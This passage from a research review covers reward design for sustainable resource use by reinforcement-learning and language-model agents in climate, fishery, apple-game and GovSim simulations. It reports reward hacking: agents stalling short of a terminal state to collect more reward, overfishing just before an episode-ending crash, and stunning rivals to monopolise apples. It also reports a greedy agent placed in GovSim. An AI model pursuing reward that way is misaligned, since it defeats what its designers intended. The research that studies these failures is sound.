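The study also cannot show how much task reward the agent gives up to protect the ecosystem, because the agent has no separate task reward. Output counts only through its floor and its contribution to distance.

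That measure of distance also gives the agent a strong hint about where to go. In the thesis's version, each variable is scaled from 0 to 1, and the reward is the sum of three squared distances. Renewable knowledge accounts for about 90% of the reward at the start and 57% in the green state. The term therefore directly rewards the one thing that leads to the shelter. A designer who didn't already know this might have left renewable knowledge out of the measure.

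### What happened when acting had a cost

The thesis comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it compares the same algorithms trained on three different rewards. The first was the distance reward, and the second cut that reward by half in any year the agent used one of the two measures, and by three quarters if it used both. The third gave 1 for reaching the green state, −1 for crossing a boundary and 0 otherwise.

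The table shows the share of training runs that reached the green state, averaged over three repeats of 500,000 simulated years. A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

| Reward | Deep Q-learning | Deep Q-learning with later improvements | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 59% | 65% | 12% | 60% |
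| Distance, with a cost for acting | 49% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Final outcome only | 43% | 24% | 0% | 2% |

These figures include early runs in which the agents were still learning, so they understate how well a fully trained agent does. Each run also began with slightly different levels of carbon and output, and some starting points may have made failure unavoidable. The two deep Q agents failed from exactly the same starting points, where both carbon and output were high. A large economy without enough renewable knowledge burns so much fossil fuel that it soon crosses the carbon boundary.

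When the reward included a penalty for acting, the deep Q agents still took both measures early on and then stopped acting. A2C and PPO learned never to act. Doing nothing doubled or quadrupled the current year's reward, and these agents didn't explore enough to discover that acting early would bring far more reward later. The best policy under this reward may well have protected the ecosystem, but two of the four algorithms never found it.

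The outcome-only reward specifies the goal exactly but gives the agent no guidance along the way, and all four algorithms did worse with it than with the distance reward. Part of the drop may be because the algorithms' settings weren't retuned for the new reward.

The distance reward was meant to protect the planet, but agents trained on it kept using degrowth after the world was safe, when restraining the economy no longer protected anything. The thesis suggests that they were delaying their arrival at the green state, where the run ended, to collect more reward on the way. Agents penalised for acting did not do this.

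Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* and found that the reward hardly affected the early part of the strategy. Over the first 50 actions, their deep Q agents chose both measures 75% of the time and the energy transition alone 25% of the time under all three rewards. The study set the carbon boundary at 600 GtC instead of 345. If the rest of the model is unchanged, the black state then lies inside both boundaries, and an agent with a survival reward could do nothing and let the world stagnate there.

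### Safe for decades, then over the boundary

Strnad and colleagues also used a larger model, copan:GLOBAL, with seven variables: carbon on land, in the air and underground, global temperature, population, physical capital and knowledge of renewable energy. It has a carbon boundary too, and its social floor is yearly consumption of $7,850 per person. The agent can subsidise renewables, tax carbon, protect nature, or combine these.

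Successful agents protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time. They couldn't tax carbon immediately, because that would have pushed consumption below the floor. They introduced the tax later and removed it once renewables had become cheap.

Earlier in training, agents often went through a stage of doing nothing between years 20 and 60. The simulated world stayed inside its boundaries for decades, then crossed the carbon boundary after year 100. A study that stopped at year 100 would have counted those policies as successes. Strnad and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 500 years because worlds that seemed to have settled sometimes crossed a boundary much later.

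Discounting makes such late failures hard to learn from. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, an agent whose world failed in year 100 would receive 98% as much survival reward as one whose world never failed.

With still more training, the agents got worse again. Strnad and colleagues suspect the cause is the agent's memory of past years. Once most runs succeed, the memory fills up with uneventful later years, and in a 500-year run only a tenth of the years come from the first 50, when the important decisions are made. The agent then seems to forget how to handle those early years. So a designer shouldn't assume that the most heavily trained policy is the safest, and should keep and test earlier ones.

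Errors in the agent's observations also hurt its performance a lot, especially in the larger model. Missing information mattered less. An agent that saw only population, capital and renewable knowledge took longer to learn, but eventually did about as well as one that saw all seven variables. When the smaller model's parameters varied at random from run to run, the deep Q agents coped with variations of about 3%, did noticeably worse at 10%, and were barely better than random choice when the variations were very large.

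All these experiments also assume one decision-maker for the whole planet. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) introduced agents with opposing rewards, and the simulated world then rarely reached a desirable future.

### Fisheries in which the catch was reason enough

The fishery agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* was rewarded for its discounted catch, with no ecological term. The stock's growth varied at random from year to year. The best policy, found by solving the stock model by hand, is constant escapement, which leaves the same amount of fish in the water every year.

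Over 100 simulated runs, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. It left slightly more fish than necessary, mainly because it set quotas too low when the stock was large. Large stocks were rare in the simulations, so the agent had little training on them and lost little reward by setting the wrong quotas. The extra protection was an accident of training, which could just as easily have produced quotas that were too high.

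The paper then calculated the quotas that the agent would have set for Argentine hake, whose stock fell markedly between 1986 and 2014. The quotas were well below the actual catch in every year, and the agent would eventually have closed the fishery until the stock recovered. Nobody can say whether the hake would have recovered under these quotas. But the comparison suggests that, even without a penalty for damage, a harvester that values future catches would have limited its catch much sooner than the real fishery did.

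*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* reached a similar result in a more detailed model of walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. The model tracks 20 age classes. In one year out of 40, on average, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish appear. Each run lasted 1,000 years, and the reward depended only on the catch, with no penalty for a low stock. The study used three versions of it:

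- *Total catch* adds up the weight of all the fish caught.
- *Steady catch* raises each year's catch to the power 0.6, so doubling the catch in one year increases the reward by only about half.
- *Trophy fish* counts only fish more than ten years old.

The study compared learned policies with a constant rate of fishing and with rules that stop fishing at low stocks and fish harder as the stock grows. One of those rules followed a formula recommended by the Canadian government, while an optimiser tuned the thresholds of the other. The table shows averages over 500 runs. Scores are comparable only within a column:

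| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canadian formula | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned thresholds | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, from total biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, from biomass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Reinforcement learning beat a well-tuned simple rule only for trophy fish. In that case, the agent that knew the fish's average weight stopped fishing after a large generation was born and waited until those fish were 10 to 15 years old. It then caught about three quarters of the vulnerable fish in a short burst. Young fish were spared because they had no value yet.

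The tuned thresholds are the best evidence here that a patient harvester needs no penalty. An optimiser that counted only total catch still produced a rule that closes the fishery when biomass falls below 0.42 kg per hectare. The Canadian formula closes it earlier, at 0.73 kg, and caps the yearly catch at 13% of the vulnerable fish, against 63% for the tuned rule. This extra caution lowered the total catch by about 10%. A large part of the reason for having such a rule is safety in case the model is wrong, and the simulation doesn't measure that benefit.

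The walleye model also makes recovery easy. When adults are scarce, each one produces more surviving young, so a depleted stock grows back once fishing eases. The model has no minimum population below which the fish die out, so it can't show whether an agent rewarded only for the catch would avoid an irreversible collapse.

### A predator that nobody catches

*Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) included an ecological penalty. In its most complex model, boats catch two competing species of fish, and a third species eats both. The growth rate of one fished species halves over the first century, as a crude stand-in for climate change. An episode lasts 200 years but ends early if any of the three populations falls to 0.05, about 5% to 10% of its natural level.

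The reward is the total catch, minus 100/t if such a crash happens in year t. A crash in year 10 therefore subtracts 10 units, and a crash in year 100 subtracts only 1. The crash also ends the episode, so the agent loses all later catches. If the catch were 0.1 units a year, for example, a crash in year 100 would forfeit 10 units, ten times the explicit penalty.

The fished species probably needed little help from either. Without crowding, predators or competitors, they grow by 100% a year, compared with 5% for the stock in the earlier hand calculation. By the same calculation, an agent with a discount rate of 10% and no penalty would keep 45 tonnes out of 100 of the faster-growing stock, but would wipe out the slower one.

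The predator's survival, by contrast, adds nothing to the catch, and it eats fish that the boats could sell, so an agent rewarded only for the catch might well gain from its disappearance. Most crashes in the study were of the predator. Yet the trained agent cut back fishing on both other species when predators became scarce, which left the predators more to eat. The penalty and the early ending are the likely reason, although Montealegre-Mora and colleagues never trained an agent without them for comparison.

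The agent was compared with the two standard rules of fishery management, constant escapement and *constant mortality*. Constant mortality catches a fixed share of each fished species every year. Both rules were tuned on the same reward as the agent, including the penalty, and every policy was tested in 100 episodes. The learned policy earned the most reward and rarely ended in a crash. Constant mortality came second and constant escapement last, although constant escapement is the better rule when there is only one species.

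The best constant-mortality rule still crashed in a fairly large share of episodes, because the extra catch outweighed the penalty. Lower fishing rates made crashes rare but reduced the average reward considerably (the paper gives 15% as an example of a large loss). The same penalty therefore went with frequent crashes under the constant rule and very few under the learned policy, which could respond to the number of predators. To be safe, the constant rule had to fish less all the time.

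Ending an episode at a crash can also encourage the agent to overfish just before one. In a simpler model with a single species, the trained agent correctly stopped fishing when the stock fell below its target level, but fished hard again when the stock was very low. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trace this to early training. When a crash was about to end the episode anyway, the agent earned more by catching the remaining fish than by leaving them. Crashes soon became too rare for further training to correct this behaviour. Disease could reduce a real fishery's stock to such a low level, and this policy would then wipe out the remaining fish.

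### Paying for the state of the ecosystem

The second experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* has no harvest. An ecosystem faces slowly worsening conditions, such as a rising temperature, and tips into a degraded state if they deteriorate too far. Each year the agent earns a benefit proportional to the state of the ecosystem and pays for conservation work, whose cost rises with the square of the effort. This ecological benefit is necessary here only because nothing else in the reward favours acting. Without it, only the cost would remain, and the best policy would be to do nothing.

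The degradation is hard to reverse. In the model's units, conditions start at 0.19 and the ecosystem tips at about 0.215, but it recovers only if conditions improve to 0.165. The paper compared the agent with a fixed programme that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. That programme keeps the ecosystem where it started, which is so close to the tipping point that random shocks eventually push most runs past it. The programme is then too weak to bring them back.

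The agent spent far more at the beginning and moved the ecosystem further from the tipping point. Its average reward was below the fixed programme's until around the 200th step, so the fixed programme would have looked better in an evaluation over the first few decades, despite doing worse later. Most of the agent's runs stayed in the healthy state, and it usually restored the ecosystem in those that tipped.

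In three of the 100 runs, the ecosystem degraded so far that the agent stopped trying to save it, because a rescue would have lost more reward than it was expected to gain.

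## What changes when many agents share the resource?

An agent that fishes alone can leave fish today and catch them later. When several agents draw on the same stock, a rival may catch those fish first. Each agent keeps all of its own catch but bears only part of the future loss, so it has a reason to overfish even if it values next year's catch as much as this year's.

### Two boats on one lake

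Suppose a lake holds 60 tonnes of fish and two boats fish it for two seasons. In the first season, each boat either waits or catches 20 tonnes. The remaining stock then grows by half, and in the second season the boats catch all of it and split it equally. A tonne counts the same in either season.

| First season | Boat A's total | Boat B's total | Fish left after the first season |
|---|---|---|---|
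| Both wait | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| A fishes, B waits | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Both fish | 35 | 35 | 20 |

A does better by fishing early whatever B does. It gets 50 tonnes instead of 45 if B waits, and 35 instead of 30 if B also fishes early. The same holds for B, so both fish early and end up with 35 tonnes each instead of 45.

For each tonne A catches early, it gains 1 tonne now and the second season's catch shrinks by 1.5 tonnes, but A bears only half of that loss. To make A bear all of it, a designer would have to penalise A by the other half, 0.75 per tonne caught in the first season. Fishing early would then bring A 35 instead of 50 if B waits, and 20 instead of 35 if B fishes, so waiting is better in both cases.

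Any charge above 0.25 stops early fishing in this example, but a charge only slightly above 0.25 can fail when prices change. If early fish sold for 1.4 a tonne, an owner of the whole lake would still wait, because each tonne left in the lake grows to 1.5 tonnes. A boat charged 0.25 would fish early, while a boat charged 0.75 would wait.

When N boats share the fish equally, the charge that covers the loss to the other boats is 1.5 × (N − 1)/N, which rises from 0.75 for two boats to about 1.38 for twelve. Without a charge, a boat gains by waiting only if the fish multiply more than N-fold between seasons.

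The charge also has to be for depletion rather than for every fish caught. If the boats paid 0.75 per tonne in both seasons, every total in the table would fall to a quarter of its value and fishing early would still earn the most, though a flat charge can discourage fishing if the boats also have to buy fuel. Catching a fish in the last season causes no future loss, so the right charge for it is zero.

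### The apple world

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, started a line of research on how learning agents behave in this situation. Their agents walk around a grid and earn one point for every apple they pick. The reward has no ecological term. Apples grow back faster when there are others nearby:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
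|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A patch with no apples left stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's score.

Perolat and colleagues measured sustainability as the average step at which agents pick their apples. Steady picking gives a score of about 500, while stripping the field in the first 200 steps gives about 100. Because the score measures when apples are picked and not how many remain, a group that left the field alone for 900 steps and then stripped it would score about 950.

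A single agent, on a map small enough for it to pick every apple, learned to leave enough apples to regrow and came close to the best possible policy. Twelve agents on a larger map did not learn to do this. For about the first 900 training episodes they were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful. They then learned to pick efficiently and emptied the field about halfway through each episode. When their harvest was at its lowest, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

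From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to use the beam. Agents hit by the beam can't pick apples, so fewer were harvesting at any one time and the field could regrow. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower. *Gossip Agents* (2026) therefore attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint.

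In another run, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It guarded a small territory, kept the apples there well stocked and collected more than the others, which depleted most of the map. Because it kept rivals out, it benefited from its own restraint, as a single agent does. But exclusion made the harvest less equal. On maps with walled areas that were easy to guard, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

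Recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-learning, the method Perolat and colleagues had used. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation also collapsed but did not recover, even after prolonged training.

The number of agents also matters, as the lake example suggests. In a similar apple game, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found that groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while larger groups eventually ate them all.

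### A fish market with a learning policymaker

Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, tried to change harvesters' behaviour through prices. Eight learning harvesters fish four species. If x is the amount of a species left after the catch, the next step's stock is

x × e^(g(1 − x/S))

where S is the natural level and g is the growth rate, set to 1. With S = 100, leaving 60 fish gives about 90 at the next step, and leaving 10 gives about 25. The catch is effort × stock/(2S), up to the whole stock, so the same effort catches half as many fish when the stock has halved. Effort itself costs nothing. An episode lasts up to 500 steps and ends early if any species falls almost to zero.

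Each harvester chooses how much effort to put into each species and earns money from its own sales. It observes only the previous prices and its own previous efforts and income. No harvester's reward includes an ecological term.

The comparison is with *market equilibrium*, the prices at which buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish sell. The fleet's total income then equals the buyers' total budget however much it catches, but a harvester that catches more gets a larger share. Extra fishing therefore mostly moves money between harvesters, while shrinking the stock for all of them.

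In the alternative, a ninth learning agent, the policymaker, sets the price of each species at every step. It observes the stocks, the harvesters' efforts and the buyers' demand, and its reward is

w_h × harvesters' average income + w_b × buyers' average benefit + w_s × stock term + w_f × fairness

The stock term is zero when every species is at or above its natural level. Otherwise it is negative, by the shortfall of the most depleted species. Fairness measures how evenly the gains are spread. Danassis and colleagues tested a policymaker with all four weights at 1, and four others with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0. The table gives percentage changes from market equilibrium when fish were fairly plentiful:

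| Measure | All weights 1 | Harvesters only | Buyers only | Stock only | Fairness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesters' income | −7.4 | −1.7 | −72.9 | −31.4 | −34.1 |
| Buyers' benefit | −7.0 | −24.7 | +15.4 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| Stock shortfall (less is better) | −15.3 | −2.6 | −10.6 | −21.8 | −13.0 |
| Fairness among harvesters | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Fairness among buyers | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

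With equal weights, the most depleted species averaged 28.5% below its natural level, compared with 34% at market equilibrium. Harvesters and buyers each lost about 7%. The policymaker with only the stock term protected the fish better, but harvesters' income fell by nearly a third.

The ecological term doesn't account for all of this improvement. Policymakers that gave the stock no weight also reduced the shortfall, by 13% when rewarded only for fairness and by 11% when rewarded only for buyers' benefit. These reductions are about 60% and just under half of what the stock-only policymaker achieved. In another test, the equal-weight policymaker had only rough information about what buyers wanted, and it reduced the shortfall by 22%, as much as the stock-only policymaker did. Differences of a few percentage points between columns may therefore have little to do with the weights.

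The benefits were larger when fish were scarce:

| Scarce fish | Market equilibrium | All weights 1 | Stock only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most depleted species, as a share of its natural level | 2.7% | 17.9% | 36.7% |
| Episodes that ended in depletion | 9.8% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Shortest episode (of 500 steps) | 48 | 180 | 258 |

This is good evidence that a shared price can make collapse less likely, although it didn't eliminate the risk. The welfare figures come from the setting with plentiful fish, so they don't show how much this protection reduced welfare when fish were scarce.

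The equal-weight policymaker also raised prices sharply, to an average of between 170% and 437% above market equilibrium, depending on the species. Danassis and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from equilibrium prices, which reduced the gap to between 17% and 20%. They suggest that these smaller price changes might be a realistic way to apply the method. But the average shortfall with the penalty was 33.6%, almost the same as the 34% at market equilibrium, so the penalty removed nearly all of the benefit to the fish.

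### When one harvester would fish at full effort anyway

Competition isn't the only way that market prices can empty a fishery. Danassis and colleagues prove a condition under which a single harvester in control of the whole stock earns most by fishing at full effort throughout. In their simplified market, the price at step t equals Bₜ, the buyers' combined budget. Full effort is optimal at every step up to the last one, T, if at each earlier step

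Bₜ / (largest later budget) > (1/2S) × [γe^g + (γe^g)² + … + (γe^g)^(T−t)]

The condition requires today's buyers to have so much more money than any later buyers that regrowth can't make up the difference. Here e^g is the largest factor by which the stock can grow in one step, and γ discounts later rewards, so the sum is an upper limit on what fish left in the water could still add.

In the paper's example, growth and discounting cancel exactly, 60 months remain, and the right-hand side is 47.5. Full effort would reduce the stock to less than a thousandth of its natural level in five months. Danassis and colleagues call such conditions reasonable because the number of buyers might fall over time.

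I don't find the example realistic. The condition has to hold every month, so each of the first five months' budgets must be at least 44 times any later one, and by the sixth month buyers' budgets would have fallen by a factor of about 200 million. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so full effort may well be optimal when budgets fall much less steeply. Clark's result on slow-growing species is still the better evidence that a lone owner can profit from extinction.

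### In the reward, the price or the rules of allocation

On the two-boat lake, a designer could include the missing 0.75 in each boat's reward or change the price that both boats get for early fish. The designer could also leave the reward and the price alone and change the rules on who may fish.

Adding a penalty to the reward is the most direct option, but the designer must know how large to make it and control how every agent learns. Rewarding each agent with the group's total catch avoids choosing a weight. Under this reward, a boat that catches a tonne early gains 1 and loses the full 1.5. *Kant-Q* (2026) tried this in a simplified version of a fishery first built for language-model agents. The agents learned the right total catch but split it unequally, since the shared reward is the same whoever catches the fish. When all the agents had to learn a single common action, each caught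 120 tons over 12 months and the lake survived.

Caftory and colleagues had a neural network learn the reward instead. The network learned rewards for single actions that would explain a ranking of whole episodes of the apple game by total harvest. In one version, the learned reward was lower for picking an isolated apple than for picking one with four neighbours, which amounts to a depletion penalty. Agents trained on this reward avoided a lasting collapse, but so did agents trained on a second version that did not clearly distinguish isolated from clustered apples. The lower reward for isolated apples may therefore not be what prevented the collapse.

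Neither Caftory and colleagues nor Danassis and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights for individual harvesters. Two recent studies vary the size of a penalty, but they use mathematical models of how strategies spread through a population, not reinforcement-learning agents. *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications* (2025) penalised harvesting above a threshold. A penalty of 0.2 had little effect, a penalty of 1 had more, and with a penalty of 5 most of the population harvested at about the threshold. The model has no stock that responds to the harvest, so it can't show whether a resource would survive.

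*Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) includes a changing resource, with punishment for defectors when the resource is scarce. If the punishment is just strong enough to produce some cooperation, the resource can still be completely depleted. An experimenter who measured only cooperation might mistake this for partial success.

A shared price affects every harvester that sells in the market, regardless of who built the harvester or what its reward contains. But a price can directly protect only what people sell. A predator that nobody catches has no price, so the policymaker would have to protect it by making its prey less profitable to fish. The policymaker also needs a good estimate of each species' stock.

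**The rules of allocation.** *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) tests this option with people. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round a planner hands out some of the pool, and each player decides how much to return and how much to keep. Returned units grow by 40% before they go back into the pool, which can't exceed 200 or recover from zero. If the planner hands out everything, the players must return about 71% of it to refill the pool.

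Koster and colleagues trained a planner on neural networks that imitated earlier human players. Its reward was the players' total earnings, with no separate term for the pool. They then compared it with three fixed rules, using 40 new groups for each:

| Allocation rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
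| Proportional to each player's last return | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 36% or 55% |

(The paper's wording implies 36%, but that doesn't match a whole number of groups, so it may mean 55% of all games.)

The learned planner also produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule, and spread them more evenly. The proportional rule permanently shut out anyone who returned nothing, while the learned planner typically gave such players nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. The planner was stricter when the pool was low.

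Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simple rule. It divides a fraction (pool/200)²² of the pool equally among the players, and the rest in proportion to what each last returned. With 190 units in the pool, about a third is divided equally, and with 150 units almost none is. Players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned planner, with less inequality. A retrained planner later earned them somewhat more, but they preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. In a real fishery, where people have to accept their quotas, that may matter more than a catch a few per cent larger.

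The retrained planner's effect also lasted. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from the first to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. By contrast, in *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) changed only the default amount that people took from a shared resource. A low default reduced extraction at first, but the effect soon faded.

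The planner protected the pool only because the players' earnings depended on it, much as a patient fishing agent protects its future catch. Unlike fish, which breed if people leave them alone, the pool grows only when people put something back.

Agents can sometimes avoid collapse without any of these changes. In an earlier version of the fishery, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, let the harvesters see an arbitrary repeating signal, comparable to a date, which they could use to learn to take turns. Their combined income rose by 258% on average, and the range of conditions in which they fished sustainably widened by 46%. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, gave each agent an internal trust score based on its recent experience, and these agents left more of a shared resource unused than agents without the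 score. Some overuse evidently comes from poor coordination, and using a penalty to fix that part may sacrifice more task reward than necessary.

### Agents that carry no penalty

On the two-boat lake, suppose only boat A has the charge of 0.75. A waits and B fishes early, so A ends up with 30 tonnes and B with 50. Without any charge, each would have had 35. A's restraint leaves 40 tonnes in the lake after the first season instead of 20, but only because B can't catch more than 20 in the first season. If B could catch any amount, it would take all 60, because it gains 0.25 from every tonne it catches early. A would then get nothing, and its charge would save no fish.

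Changing how damage is measured doesn't stop one agent from taking what another leaves. A penalty on agent A's own catch makes A hold back, which leaves more for agent B. A penalty on the fall in the shared stock also penalises A for what B takes. If B will take whatever A leaves, A can't reduce the damage by holding back, so the stock penalty gives it no reason to.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured how much a greedy agent can gain in a two-agent apple game. When one agent was greedy and the other held back, the greedy one earned about 0.9 per step and the other about −0.01. When both were greedy, each earned about 0.06, so the restrained agent would have done better by being greedy too. The greedy agents also stunned their opponents, so overharvesting doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither agent had an ecological penalty, but an agent that holds back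 because of one would be at the same disadvantage.

People also take advantage of each other's restraint. In Koster and colleagues' game, equal shares gave players the strongest incentive to keep everything and let others refill the pool, and only 5% of the games with equal shares lasted.

A developer who adds a penalty to one fishing agent therefore risks losing income to competitors without protecting the stock. When agents from several developers use the same resource, this is a strong reason to prefer a shared price or an allocation rule, since both apply to an agent whether or not its reward includes a penalty. Both still require enforcement, which is automatic in a simulation, whereas the operator of a real boat can land the catch in another port or ignore the quota.

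## Has any of this been shown for language-model agents?

Only part of this has been shown for language-model agents. Researchers have tested whether these agents exhaust a shared resource or approve ecologically harmful projects, and have changed the outcome by altering instructions, rules, prices or training text. None of the experiments below adds an ecological penalty to a reinforcement-learning reward, so none measures how a penalty weight λ changes a language model's behaviour.

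An agent that learns to fish by trial and error starts with no knowledge of fish, and its reward shapes everything it does. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before it encounters the fishery. The designer describes the fishery in words, and the model replies in words. The designer may score its catch, but in these experiments the score doesn't retrain the model.

### GovSim: five agents and a lake

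*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of games about shared resources. In the fishery game, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents discuss them in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton maximum. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. A full game lasts 12 months.

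The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each, because the remaining 50 tons then double to 100. Two more games use the same arithmetic. In the pasture game, shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution game, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a shared river.

*Survival time* is the number of months before collapse, and *total gain* is what one agent collects over the game. An agent that takes its sustainable share every month gains 120, while five agents that empty the lake in the first month gain 20 each on average. Piatti and colleagues ran each game five times per model, which gives 15 games:

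| Model | Games that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average survival (months) | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 1.0 | 20 |

Eight of the 13 models in the main results never completed a game, and most of those collapsed in the first month. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the failures are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

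Many of the agents apparently failed to work out what their catch would do to the lake, so competition for the fish was only part of the problem. When the models had to choose a harvest without any group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in survival time.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a given amount, the resource would shrink the next month. They call this *universalization*, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The added sentence lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's gain by 29 units. But it also contained the sustainable limit as a number, so the improvement may come from doing the arithmetic for the agents and not from moral reasoning.

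Discussion also helped, and removing it increased overuse by 22% among the four models that survived most often. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

Such agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and disregard everyone else's welfare. The share of games that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell by nearly half. In one game that went well, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

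### The same game with newer models and other prompts

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery game with three runs per set-up. They confirmed that large models could sustain the lake with or without the universalization sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. The fishery is the easiest of the three games, so this is a limited check on the original results.

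They also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, and report that strong models can lead weak ones to behave more like the strong ones. This is consistent with the newcomer result, because a weak model may overfish by miscalculating, which others can correct, whereas the newcomer was instructed to be greedy.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussion and changed how the agents reason. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, played 50 games of each type. Their own method instructs each agent to check whether the work is already divided up, and whether the task needs everyone at once, has to be shared out, or comes in stages. The agent then takes the part that matches its label, from A0 to A4. The instructions don't mention ecology or tell the agents to conserve anything.

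The table compares it with three of the six alternatives. Survival appears to mean the share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, because games that collapsed in the first round score 8.3%, or one twelfth. Catch is counted for the whole group, and sustainable harvesting yields 600.

| How the agents reason | Fishery: survival, catch | Pasture: survival, catch | Pollution: survival, catch |
|---|---|---|---|
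| Step by step from the situation | 47%, 226 | 21%, 129 | 12%, 109 |
| By predicting the other agents | 63%, 357 | 20%, 144 | 14%, 122 |
| By rejecting arbitrary conventions | 84%, 525 | 50%, 257 | 44%, 244 |
| By dividing up the task | 99%, 550 | 72%, 254 | 85%, 397 |

Predicting what the other agents would do helped little outside the fishery. An agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first, which is the usual problem with a shared resource. Dividing up the task worked much better, but only if the agents divided the right amount. When Yuan and colleagues removed the question about who owns what, average survival fell from 85% to 58% because the agents shared out the entire resource instead of the sustainable harvest.

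Longer survival also does not always mean a larger harvest. In the pasture game, the best method kept the grass alive for 72% of the rounds but collected 254 units, slightly less than a method that kept it alive for half of them.

The differences between columns are at least as important as those between rows, because they show that success in one game doesn't guarantee success in another, even though all three have the same arithmetic. Agents that reasoned step by step lasted four times as long in the fishing game as in the pollution game. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and pollution games are harder because agents have to connect two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

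### Caps, norms and prices

A designer who can't retrain an agent can still change the rules it works under. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared several rules in a one-round game. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity, and each requests an amount for its own task. If the requests add up to more than 100, each agent gets a share in proportion to its request, so an agent can get more by exaggerating its needs. The game doesn't model an ecosystem, and it has no resource stock that could collapse.

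The table shows results for one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, instructed to maximise the welfare of the whole group. Efficiency is best at 1, and over-claiming measures how far requests exceeded what the tasks needed.

| Rule | Efficiency | Over-claiming |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Cap of 30, number hidden | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Cap of 30, number shown | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Cap shown, plus a norm to request only what the task needs | 0.930 | 0 |
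| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

Congestion pricing, which generally means charging more for a resource when demand is high, did slightly better than the hidden cap. Yet the same model did better still with no rule when instructed to maximise its own payoff, reaching an efficiency of 0.997 with no over-claiming. With the group instruction, some agents reasoned that serving everyone justified requesting enough for everyone. The rules in the table therefore mostly repaired damage that this well-meant instruction had caused. Abdullah X found this pattern after the main analysis, in only one of four models, and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

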